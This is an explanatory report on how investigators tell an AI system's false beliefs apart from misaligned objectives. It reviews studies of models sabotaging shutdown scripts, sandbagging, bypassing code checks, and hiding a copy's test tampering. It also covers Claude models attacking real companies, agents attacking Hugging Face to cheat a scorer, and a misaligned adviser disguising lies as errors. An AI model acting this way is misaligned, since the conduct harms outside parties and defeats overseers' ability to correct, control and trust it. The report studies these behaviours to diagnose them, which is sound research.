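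Other users have confirmation bias. The more confident they are that an option is good, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. An observer can expose this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, in this case, a finite run of forced failures is enough to tell the two apart to a chosen accuracy. In one set of simulations, about 16 forced failures did so with 95% accuracy, although the proof guaranteed success only after 260.

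These two results are about different biases. The proof that watching isn't enough covers only the fixed bias, and nobody has shown whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias. Forced failures don't always reveal the fixed bias either. A user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will see every forced failure correctly, just as an unbiased user would. An intervention can separate two explanations only if they predict different reactions to it, which is also why the clinic's test misses the assistant that halves every figure.

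Several assumptions would have to carry over before the positive result applied to an AI system under test:

- **The system learns from outcomes during the test.** A triage assistant that reads each chart in a new conversation does not.
- **The investigator knows how the system chooses, apart from the bias in question.** Biechy and colleagues note that habits, risk preferences or changing goals could also explain people's choices.
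- **The system's objective is known and stays fixed.** Every user in the model wants successes, so the model leaves out misalignment altogether.
- **The system takes the forced failures as real.** A language model may suspect a test.

Some evidence suggests that language models can show this sort of confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, a history of an option's results and then showed it a failure. It reported the failure as a success up to 35% of the time, generally more often when the history had made it more confident. It always reported real successes correctly. A confident triage assistant might misread a correction in the same way, so the clinic should have it repeat the figure before it decides.

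### Guaranteeing the outcome

An investigator can also change the situation to find out which outcome a system is steering toward. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it guaranteed the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

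The clinic can use this test to find out why the assistant flags a patient with a 60% risk. The assistant may be trying to get the patient seen, or training may have led it to value flags for their own sake. The clinic tells it that a doctor will see this patient whether or not it flags them. An assistant that flags patients to get them seen then has no reason to flag this one, while an assistant that values flags will still do so.

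Ward and colleagues prove that watching for a change in behaviour gives the same answer as examining the agent's beliefs and utilities if two conditions hold. The agent must choose the best available action after every change the tester makes, and it must keep its original action only when that action is better for its goals than the alternative. The second condition can easily fail here. Once the doctor's visit is certain, flagging and not flagging are equally good, so an assistant that only wants patients seen may keep flagging even though it gains nothing. The clinic can break the tie by allowing only ten flags a day, so that an unnecessary flag uses up one that another patient may need.

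The test is less helpful with the 30% patient. Suppose the clinic says that a nurse with nothing else to do will see anyone the assistant flags, so a false alarm will do no harm. The assistant that halves the odds and the one with a ratio of 2 will both flag the patient, because any risk of illness now justifies a flag. An assistant that learned in training to keep its list of flags short still won't flag the patient. The clinic can therefore detect an objective that includes an outcome it never asked for, but not one that includes only the outcomes it asked for and weights them incorrectly.

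An agent can have several reasons for the same action, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that an outcome wasn't one of them. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still headed for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself for going there. To rule it out as one of several reasons, the researchers would have had to guarantee the coin in combination with other outcomes.

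With a language model, the investigator usually guarantees an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, but that sentence may change more than the outcome. When a user reported a possible heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin instead, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Interpreted the same way, the refusal would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have realised what the text described until the user named C-4, or it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named it. The added sentence would have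 changed GPT-4's beliefs in the first case and its objective in the second, so the test does not show which of the two explains the original translation.

Guaranteeing an irrelevant outcome is a useful control. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user had said it, but continued if the user said "apple". It also helps to repeat the test, as Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) did with many multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. A model passed a question if it gave a helpful answer, such as recommending a painkiller, and switched to another helpful answer after learning that the user had already taken one. The largest models of the time came close to a perfect score.

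An investigator can also prevent the outcome instead of guaranteeing it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which an agent intends the effects without which it would consider its action a failure. The clinic could tell the assistant that its flag got lost and nobody has seen the patient. An assistant that wanted the patient seen should flag the patient again.

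### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The benign explanation given earlier for models disabling a shutdown mechanism is still disputed. In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine they were running on. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script so they could finish. According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 trials. Some models also sabotaged the script after being told to allow the shutdown.

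Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems until there were none left and then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down, so complying meant never submitting anything. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each version. They counted a trial as compliant only if the model immediately requested another problem or, in the last version, accepted a shutdown that came after it had submitted its answers.

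| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance mention, and shutdown only after the model submits its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the two prompts that gave it priority, in 500 trials. (A perfect record over 1,000 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.)

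The 7% figure makes Gemini look more resistant than it was. In that version, nobody had told it in advance to accept a shutdown, and saving its results or submitting its answers early counted as non-compliance, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The prompt that reached 100% made two changes at once. It gave shutdown priority, and it told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped making requests, mistakenly believing that this was how to accept a shutdown.

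Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions were less successful. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown. How often they did so varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction, but some interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. News Ghana reports that Grok 4 sabotaged the shutdown in 92.6% of trials at baseline, 72% with an explicit instruction to comply, and 97% with that instruction in the system prompt.

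The wording of the prompts explains part of the difference between the two sets of results. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own set-up, they eliminated less of the resistance than its own prompts did. But Google DeepMind tested only three models, and Grok 4 wasn't one of them.

Neither group claims to have found a survival drive. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, and Palisade Research says in *Help keep AI under human control* that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. Google DeepMind thinks both sets of results are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation, but that the models are too sensitive to wording for this experiment to measure one. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that Palisade saw more resistance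 after telling models they would "never run again". In Google DeepMind's experiment, the threat of replacement made no difference once shutdown clearly had priority. Both findings would fit a weak preference that clear instructions can override, or a model playing a character in what it takes to be a story.

Both sides have since been cautious about what such experiments can show. Palisade Research says that behavioural studies mostly prove that a model can do something, and reveal less about when and why it does. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a later Alignment Forum post, warns that conflicting instructions can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is an artefact of the test.

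### Did the clarification inform the models or command them?

Telling a model that shutdown takes priority informs it about what the user wants, but also gives it a stronger order. A model that wanted to serve the user and had wrongly guessed that the maths came first would comply once it was corrected. A model that cares more about finishing tasks than its user does, but also cares about obeying instructions, would comply once the order was strong enough. Compliance would rise from 84% to 100% in either case. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes careful changes to the prompt or environment as the most effective way to verify a hypothesis about a model's behaviour, but also raises the general form of this problem, which is how an investigator can know what a change really altered.

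In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one commenter defended the second explanation, arguing that models recognise that staying on helps with almost any goal, and for now give explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that the model had a task that shutdown would interrupt, and that this explained the results without any general drive to preserve itself. That answers the claim about self-preservation, but a model that puts its task above the user's wish to stop it would still be misaligned as defined here.

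Gemini's written reasoning somewhat supports the first explanation. The researchers used a language model, with some human checks, to classify the reasoning in trials where Gemini didn't comply. The possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge came up in 33% of these trials without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the much smaller number with one. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably think the announcement is part of the puzzle. But in the trials where Gemini disobeyed the advance instruction, it also wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. It may have been both unsure what the user wanted and too attached to finishing.

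Gemini always complied when shutdown came after the answers were in. This is evidence against a strong wish to keep running, but it doesn't rule out that Gemini overvalued finishing the task, because by then it had already finished.

Palisade's system-prompt result is harder to explain by ignorance of the user's wishes. The model gets the same instruction whether it appears in the system prompt or the user message, so if ignorance were the only problem, moving the instruction shouldn't make the model resist more. The model might still have assumed that the user's request to solve the problems replaced the earlier instruction. Ignorance is therefore a reasonable explanation for much of what Gemini did in Google DeepMind's experiment, but a poor one for Grok 4's 97% resistance rate, unless Grok 4 also mistook the shutdown for a puzzle.

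A better test would give the information without the order. The user could mention that a colleague has already solved the problems and that someone else needs the machine. A model that was only trying to help would then have no reason to carry on, so carrying on would suggest that it was attached to finishing the task. Before the notice appears, the researchers could also ask the model whether the user would want it to accept a shutdown. If it says yes and then disables the script, it knew what the user wanted, assuming that it answered honestly and believed the notice.

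The clinic faces the same ambiguity when it states its ratio of 4 and the assistant starts flagging the 30% patient. It could state the ratio while discussing an asthma patient, explain that it applies to every illness, and later give the assistant a diabetes chart without repeating it. An assistant that had been guessing at the ratio should now use 4 for both patients. If the assistant goes back to acting on a ratio of 2, the clinic should repeat the ratio just before another diabetes chart, in case the assistant forgot it. An assistant that uses 4 only when the clinic has just said so may be forgetful or merely obedient. If it can still state the ratio correctly when asked but doesn't apply it, forgetting is much less likely to be the explanation.

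## Investigating why a model misbehaved in a particular case

After an incident, an investigator usually has one record of what the model did and has to work out why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work model forensics. The aim is to find out whether the model made a mistake or knew it was going against what the user wanted.

### From written reasoning to an experiment

*Model Incrimination* (2026), later retitled *Model Forensics*, describes a two-step method. The investigator first reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and lists possible explanations for the behaviour. This reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, so the investigator then tests each explanation by changing the prompt or the environment and checking whether the behaviour changes as that explanation predicts. Because nobody knows the true cause, the investigator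 looks for agreement among several independent experiments.

Suppose the triage assistant leaves the 30% patient unflagged and its reasoning mentions that the ward is full. The investigator can delete the note about the ward and rerun the case. If the assistant now flags the patient, the note affected its decision. The investigator still has to find out whether the assistant thought the clinic wanted fewer flags on busy days or had its own reasons for sparing the ward.

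The paper tries the method in six environments where models do something worrying. The table shows five cases that the same group has described in the paper and in forum posts.

| Case | What the model did | Main explanation | Most telling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding email | Kimi K2.5 revealed a client's abuses in a pitch it was meant to improve | Ethical concern, among other motives | Removing the ethical content cut disclosures from 65% to 35% |
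| Tampered test | DeepSeek R1 hid that an earlier copy of itself had made a test too easy | Consistency with its earlier self | Hiding fell from 47% to 7% when an employee had done the tampering |
| Code check | Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a check instead of fixing the errors it found | Avoiding effort | It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix |
| Maths test | DeepSeek R1 underperformed on purpose | It took a document for an instruction | Edits that made the document less like an instruction stopped it |
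| Prompt writing | Kimi K2 Thinking copied known answers into a prompt it was meant to improve | Poor judgement | It stopped when it had to note each turn whether it was doing this |

The funding email shows that an investigator who changes one thing at a time can miss a motive when another is enough to produce the behaviour. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues gave Kimi company files showing that the main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. When they replaced these with harmless files, Kimi disclosed nothing, so the original files had triggered the behaviour. Moving the company to Sweden only lowered the disclosure rate from 65% to 59%. But after the researchers had removed several of Kimi's other reasons to disclose, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

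Kimi's explanations depended on how the researchers asked. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors every time and ethics 84% of the time, although removing the ethical content had a much larger effect than removing the risk to investors. When it had to rank its reasons, it most often put human rights first. Kimi disclosed the abuses in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 29% of those to a reporter, which is hard to explain if its only motive was to expose them. Its user had asked for a compelling pitch, so by this report's definition Kimi was acting on a different objective, even if many people would approve of it.

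In the tampered test, R1 had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. R1 might have answered no because it thought the question didn't cover the note its earlier copy had left. To check this, the researchers changed the note to say that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it understood the question. When the researchers removed sentences about shared identity from R1's reasoning as R1 produced it, the rate of hiding fell from 47% to 33%. Those sentences contributed to the behaviour but don't account for most of it.

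In the code check, the verdict can depend on the definition of misalignment. When the researchers described the situation to Kimi K2 Thinking in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it didn't seem to think that was the right thing to do. The researchers also let it choose how widely its work would be reviewed. A narrow review would miss the shortcut, so a model trying to hide the shortcut should choose one more often after taking it than after fixing all the errors. The researchers never saw that difference. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the model was lazy but finds no substantial evidence of misalignment, which it defines as knowingly going against the user. It adds that the model might have suspected a test or misunderstood the review options. By the definitions used here, a model that wants to save effort when the user doesn't want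 it to already has a different objective.

The conclusion about prompt writing is less certain. Kimi K2 Thinking had to note on each turn whether it was copying answers. This may have made it think about what it was doing, but it may also have suggested that someone would read the notes. A model that copied answers only when it expected nobody to notice would also have stopped.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that prompting rarely stopped it, but that it mostly played fairly against a human opponent. It could evidently follow the rules. It may have cared more about them when a person would lose out, or it may have taken the human opponent as a sign that the rules were meant seriously.

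### The disagreement over o3

The maths test comes from earlier work on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model finds a document saying that it won't be deployed if it scores too well. It might then do badly so that it gets deployed, or because it interprets the document as an instruction to do badly.

Singh and colleagues wrote edits meant to remove only the second reason. They deleted a sentence about deployment that had confused R1, made the document longer so that it looked less like an instruction, and added a comment that models should ignore the document because it was for developers. The edits stopped the sandbagging in R1 and then in OpenAI's o3, and the researchers leaned towards thinking that o3 had also been confused or trying to please.

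A critic who knew the o3 case well objected that some combination of edits will almost always make a behaviour disappear, which lets an investigator say the model was confused. Other experiments on o3 suggested that its underperformance depended on what a high score would mean for deployment, which confusion about the instructions doesn't explain. The critic also warned that models often use motivated reasoning to conclude that the user wanted what they did, so an investigator who readily accepts confusion as an explanation will excuse misaligned models.

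The investigators replied that they had developed the edits on R1 and applied them to o3 once, rather than searching for edits that happened to work. They had also ruled out simply telling the model not to sandbag. But they accepted that the critic's further evidence answered their objections. They said they hadn't investigated o3 rigorously and should have either discussed the earlier results or left o3 out. They also agreed that it would be good to test how R1 responds to different consequences.

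The edits did not separate the two explanations as well as the investigators intended. Deleting a sentence about deployment may remove a motive as well as a source of confusion, and a comment telling models to ignore a document is itself an instruction. A more informative test would keep the document's form and change only the consequence, so that a high score no longer affects deployment. A model that underperformed in order to be deployed should then do its best, while one that treats any mention of a score limit as a request should still underperform.

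### Claude models in real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been misinformed from the start. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic had to explain why they carried on as signs that they were online accumulated.

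In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought this claim was too strong to base only on what the models said they believed. Since July, its researchers had stopped transcripts partway through to ask the models questions, edited transcripts and rerun them, and used tools meant to put a model's internal activity into words.

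| Model | Did it take the targets to be real? | Did it think it had permission? | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Usually | An explicit ban on access |
| Internal research model | No, until it recognised a company's name | It took the systems for part of the exercise | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It usually said no | It treated its actions as part of the exercise | An unambiguous statement that the system was real |
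| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It took them for exercise systems | Yes | Anthropic has not tested this |

Opus 4.7 had a false belief about permission. In 89% of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it was authorised to act. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made little difference, with the model interacting with the company's system in 67% of runs, down from 69%. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and almost all of the remaining interaction was only reading data. A direct message from the operator cut it to zero. But the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, even though it conceded, whenever the researchers asked who had authorised it, that it had no authorisation for a real company's system. It could have corrected its own belief but almost never tried.

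The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a replica. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript makes it look more cautious than it usually was. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. A neutral sentence inserted in the same place raised the rate only to 14%.

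When the instructions gave this model a way to end the task without penalty, it gave up in every run soon after its original target went offline. It therefore seems to have had a false belief, some reluctance to harm outsiders, and a strong drive to finish. That drive may have helped produce the false belief. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, but the model itself had interpreted only 31% of it that way.

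### Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to diagnose. When fresh copies of the model were shown each output from the incident separately, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it with a bias towards continuing.

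That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model commented only when it chose to. They also hadn't seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access and so gave the original model good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet. One output that was ten times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation would raise the chance that the internet was real from 1% to only 9%. But three independent outputs like that would raise it to 91%, and the model took more than 1,800 actions. It could keep dismissing the evidence only by assuming that one very elaborate simulation explained all of it.

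The reruns are better evidence about Mythos 5's objective. The researchers added signs that the system was real just as the model was about to commit to its plan. With these signs, the model wrote that the system might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without them. A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route to the harmful step, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

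Under the triage threshold, if attacking a real company is k times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, an agent should stop once the chance that the company is real reaches 1/(1 + k). An agent that attacks at a 50% chance acts as if k is below 1. Even an agent that attacks at a 5% chance acts as if k is below 19, which is a low value for harm to outsiders. So being sincerely unsure whether the target is real doesn't excuse going ahead.

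But we don't know what probability Mythos 5 acted on. In one exchange, before it had done any serious harm, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question came with a promise that operators wouldn't read the answer, compared with 13% without that promise. Its statements depended on more than the evidence, so the added signs may also have changed what it wrote more than what it believed.

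A reminder to leave other systems alone also lost its effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. The model clearly understood the limit. It may have lost track of it, or it may have obeyed only while the reminder was recent, and these reruns don't show which.

The tools for reading internal activity suggested that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called it simulated. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence, because the tools can produce made-up explanations. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and no single cause of the behavior in the model's training. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

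The incident also shows a risk of starting with the written reasoning. An AI monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat them as having no real consequences. When the monitor read the same transcript without the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

### What the Hugging Face agents believed

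In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help them cheat on the test and because they were inclined to help one another.

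The agents also had an important false belief about the scorer. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and within hours they had found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers produced this way, and they wanted data from Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

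Correcting that belief would have removed most of the reason for the attack, but it wouldn't have made the agents honest. An agent that knew how the scorer worked could have cheated without attacking anyone. The false belief helps explain why the agents chose to attack Hugging Face, but they were looking for a way to cheat because they wanted a passing score by any means.

METR's evidence is mostly what the agents wrote, in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents' actions support this evidence, since researching how to hide an answer's source would have been pointless unless they expected the scorer to object to that source. But METR couldn't query the main model involved, so it couldn't rerun that model with a correct description of the scorer. It also had to rely on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to read most of the material. Agents had falsified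 some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

Under the agreed scope, METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions all bear on whether the agents' willingness to cheat was a stable objective or a response to an unusual test.

### Anecdotes, controls and words about minds

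Investigators of public incidents usually have much less to work with. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane and colleagues score incidents from transcripts that users post online, and they assume ordinary error by default. That is sensible when nobody can rerun the case, but it doesn't establish the cause. If a user posted a transcript of the triage assistant missing one patient, they would score it as an error even if the assistant was acting on a ratio of 2. Users also tend to post what surprises them, so the collection can't show how often models misbehave.

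In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers took such moments as evidence of real language. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming, and ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions, state their theories clearly, and avoid unwarranted language about mental states. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) also argue that vague concepts and too few causal experiments lead researchers to read too much into models' behaviour.

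Individual incidents are still useful despite these warnings, because one transcript is enough to show that a model can attack a real company. Estimating how likely the model is to do so again, or to stop, requires repeated runs, so the 5.5% figure from the reruns matters more than the single time the internal research model held back.

The recent investigations use better controls than the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. In one of those studies, the prompt told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", and the model then disabled an oversight mechanism. Without a version of the prompt that omits those words, it is hard to tell whether the model was pursuing its own goal or following an order. The harmless files in the funding case and the neutral sentence in Anthropic's reruns rule out some explanations of this kind. METR's study of the main model has no equivalent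 control.

Mental language is harder to avoid here, because investigators are asking what the model believed and what it was aiming for. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, which gives the word a testable meaning. Calling a model "reckless" also implies a comparison with what a careful model would have done. Anthropic tried to make that comparison by giving other models Mythos 5's transcript up to just before it committed to its plan, and sampling only their next step. Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of reruns from that point, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. But Opus 5 was continuing another model's work, which may have made it more willing to question the plan.

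## When a system can pass off its aims as ignorance

The tests so far work if the system responds the same way no matter what the investigator will do with the result. Suppose the clinic retrains a misinformed assistant but replaces a misaligned one, and the assistant knows this. The assistant with correct odds and a ratio of 2 now has a reason to look misinformed. It can halve the odds in every risk it reports, which validity tests for stated beliefs can't detect. When the clinic corrects it about the 30% patient, it can flag that patient and keep understating the other patients' risks, so it gives up only one decision and avoids being replaced.

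### Why honest mistakes give cover

Economists have studied the same problem in human advisers. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. Advisers can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so even a hostile one has a reason to give good advice for a while and eventually exploit the reputation this builds. In Sobel's model the adviser knows the truth exactly, so a single false report reveals that the adviser is hostile.

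Real advisers make honest mistakes, which makes lies harder to spot. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to insiders whose private information is unreliable, so a false announcement might be a lie or an honest error. They find that an opportunistic insider can mislead the market repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain of it.

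The more often honest advisers make mistakes, the more easily a misaligned adviser can pass off its wrong forecasts as honest errors. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that an adviser is misaligned, and expects a misaligned adviser's forecasts to be wrong 40% of the time. If the adviser gets one forecast wrong, then by Bayes' rule the user should multiply the odds of misalignment, 1 to 9, by 40% divided by an honest adviser's error rate.

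| Honest adviser's error rate | Chance of misalignment after one wrong forecast |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 30% | 13% |

If honest advisers err 20% of the time, each correct forecast multiplies the odds by 60/80, or 0.75. Three correct forecasts after the wrong one lower the estimate to 8.6%, below its starting value.

The user would still detect an adviser with a 40% error rate, because 40 wrong forecasts out of 100 would raise the estimate above 99.9%. But if the adviser lied less often, so that it was wrong 25% of the time, and the user suspected exactly that rate, 25 wrong forecasts out of 100 would raise the estimate only from 10% to 19%. The adviser can also lie only when it gains the most from doing so, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee that the errors do little harm.

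Checking whether the errors all favour the adviser is of limited help, because a sincere false belief can also push every error in one direction. Benabou and Laroque conclude that where honesty is hard to verify, it may be necessary to restrict insiders' trading, which removes the reason to lie and so the need to detect lies.

### What experts do for themselves

Human experts often face the same decisions as the people they advise, so investigators can better test an expert's sincerity by checking whether they follow their own advice. Someone who sincerely believes bad advice will usually follow it too.

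Estate agents don't follow the advice they give clients. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared sales of agents' own homes with sales of their clients' homes. The agents' homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is about $11,000. If an agent keeps 1.5% of the price, getting a client that extra $11,000 would earn the agent only about $170 for another week and a half of work.

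If agents didn't know that waiting brings a higher price, they would presumably sell their own homes quickly too. The comparison is imperfect because it controls only for observed features of the homes. Agents may keep their homes in better condition, or be able to wait longer than a client who has to move.

For financial advisers, the test pointed towards ignorance. Critics often blame expensive advice on the commissions advisers earn on the funds they sell. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised their clients to. Their data covered 3,276 advisers with personal portfolios and about 488,000 clients. The advisers' own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% their clients paid. Both groups chased past returns, and after fees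 both earned about 3% a year less than passive benchmarks.

Advisers' behavior after leaving the industry suggests that they didn't hold expensive funds just to persuade clients to buy them. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that former advisers kept investing in the same way when they had no clients left to persuade. Clients could also see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it, and the average adviser would have earned more by copying the clients' portfolios.

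These findings describe typical advisers, but some others may well be self-interested. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. The researchers also point out that a firm could profit by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds, though they don't think this happened in their sample, where the advisers were independent franchisees. The possibility is more serious with AI because developers choose which version of a system to release. A company that earned money from referrals could keep whichever triage assistant overestimated risk. The assistant would believe what it told the clinic, but the company would have a conflict of interest.

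### What "for itself" could mean for an AI system

A triage assistant has no health of its own, so the clinic can't see what it would do as a patient. But it may still use its beliefs for its own purposes. An agent on a long task writes notes, instructs copies of itself and plans around its estimates. If the assistant tells the clinic that a patient's risk is 18% but gives a figure of 30% to a copy of itself that schedules blood tests, the clinic has good reason to doubt the 18%. METR's investigators relied on similar evidence when they read the messages the Hugging Face agents sent one another.

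The clinic can also give the assistant a reason to be accurate, if it can guess the assistant's aim. Suppose the clinic suspects that the assistant understates risks to keep its list of flags short. It could tell the assistant that each ill patient it misses will add five flags to next week's list. An assistant that only wants short lists would then compare one flag today with 5 × p expected flags next week, where p is the risk it believes. It would flag a patient if it believed the risk was 30% (1.5 expected flags), but not if it believed the risk was 18% (0.9). If the assistant reports 18% and flags the patient anyway, its report was probably false. The argument over whether o3 had underperformed on purpose similarly centered on whether its scores depended on the consequences of a high score.

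In both versions of the test, an assistant that suspects a trap can accept a longer list to make its apparent ignorance look real, just as an adviser might hold bad funds to appear sincere. The study of financial advisers largely avoided this problem because advisers eventually leave the industry and then have little reason to pretend. The clinic may have no comparable moment when the assistant is sure that nobody is checking. The investigator must also guess correctly what the assistant wants, which is often what the investigator is trying to find out.

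### Limiting the harm without a diagnosis

An investigator who can't tell whether a system is misaligned can still limit what a misaligned one could do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows why checking the system's reports against established figures isn't a sufficient safeguard. Suppose a doctor knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. A detail in the patients' records divides them into two groups, one with 40% of the patients and the other with 60%. The doctor asks an AI system how many people in each group the treatment would help. In fact, it would help everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one.

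A misaligned system can report that the treatment would help nobody in the smaller group and two thirds of the larger one. The larger group is 60% of patients, and two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the known share of patients the treatment helps. The doctor then treats everyone in the larger group, and these are the patients the treatment harms. Counting 1 for each patient helped and −1 for each patient harmed, the average over all patients is −0.6, compared with 0.4 if the system had reported honestly.

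In the June 2026 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) have the user fix the share of each group to treat and the AI pick the patients, whereas earlier the AI reported figures. This stops a misaligned AI from inflating the number of treatments. With the share fixed at 40%, the worst result in the example improves from −0.6 to −0.4, and the best stays at 0.4. They show that asking for figures never gives the user a better trade-off than fixing the shares.

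Fixing the shares limits the harm, but every unit of possible gain still comes with a unit of possible loss. So a user who cares more about the worst case than the best should ignore the AI, unless there is also some way to limit what it knows.

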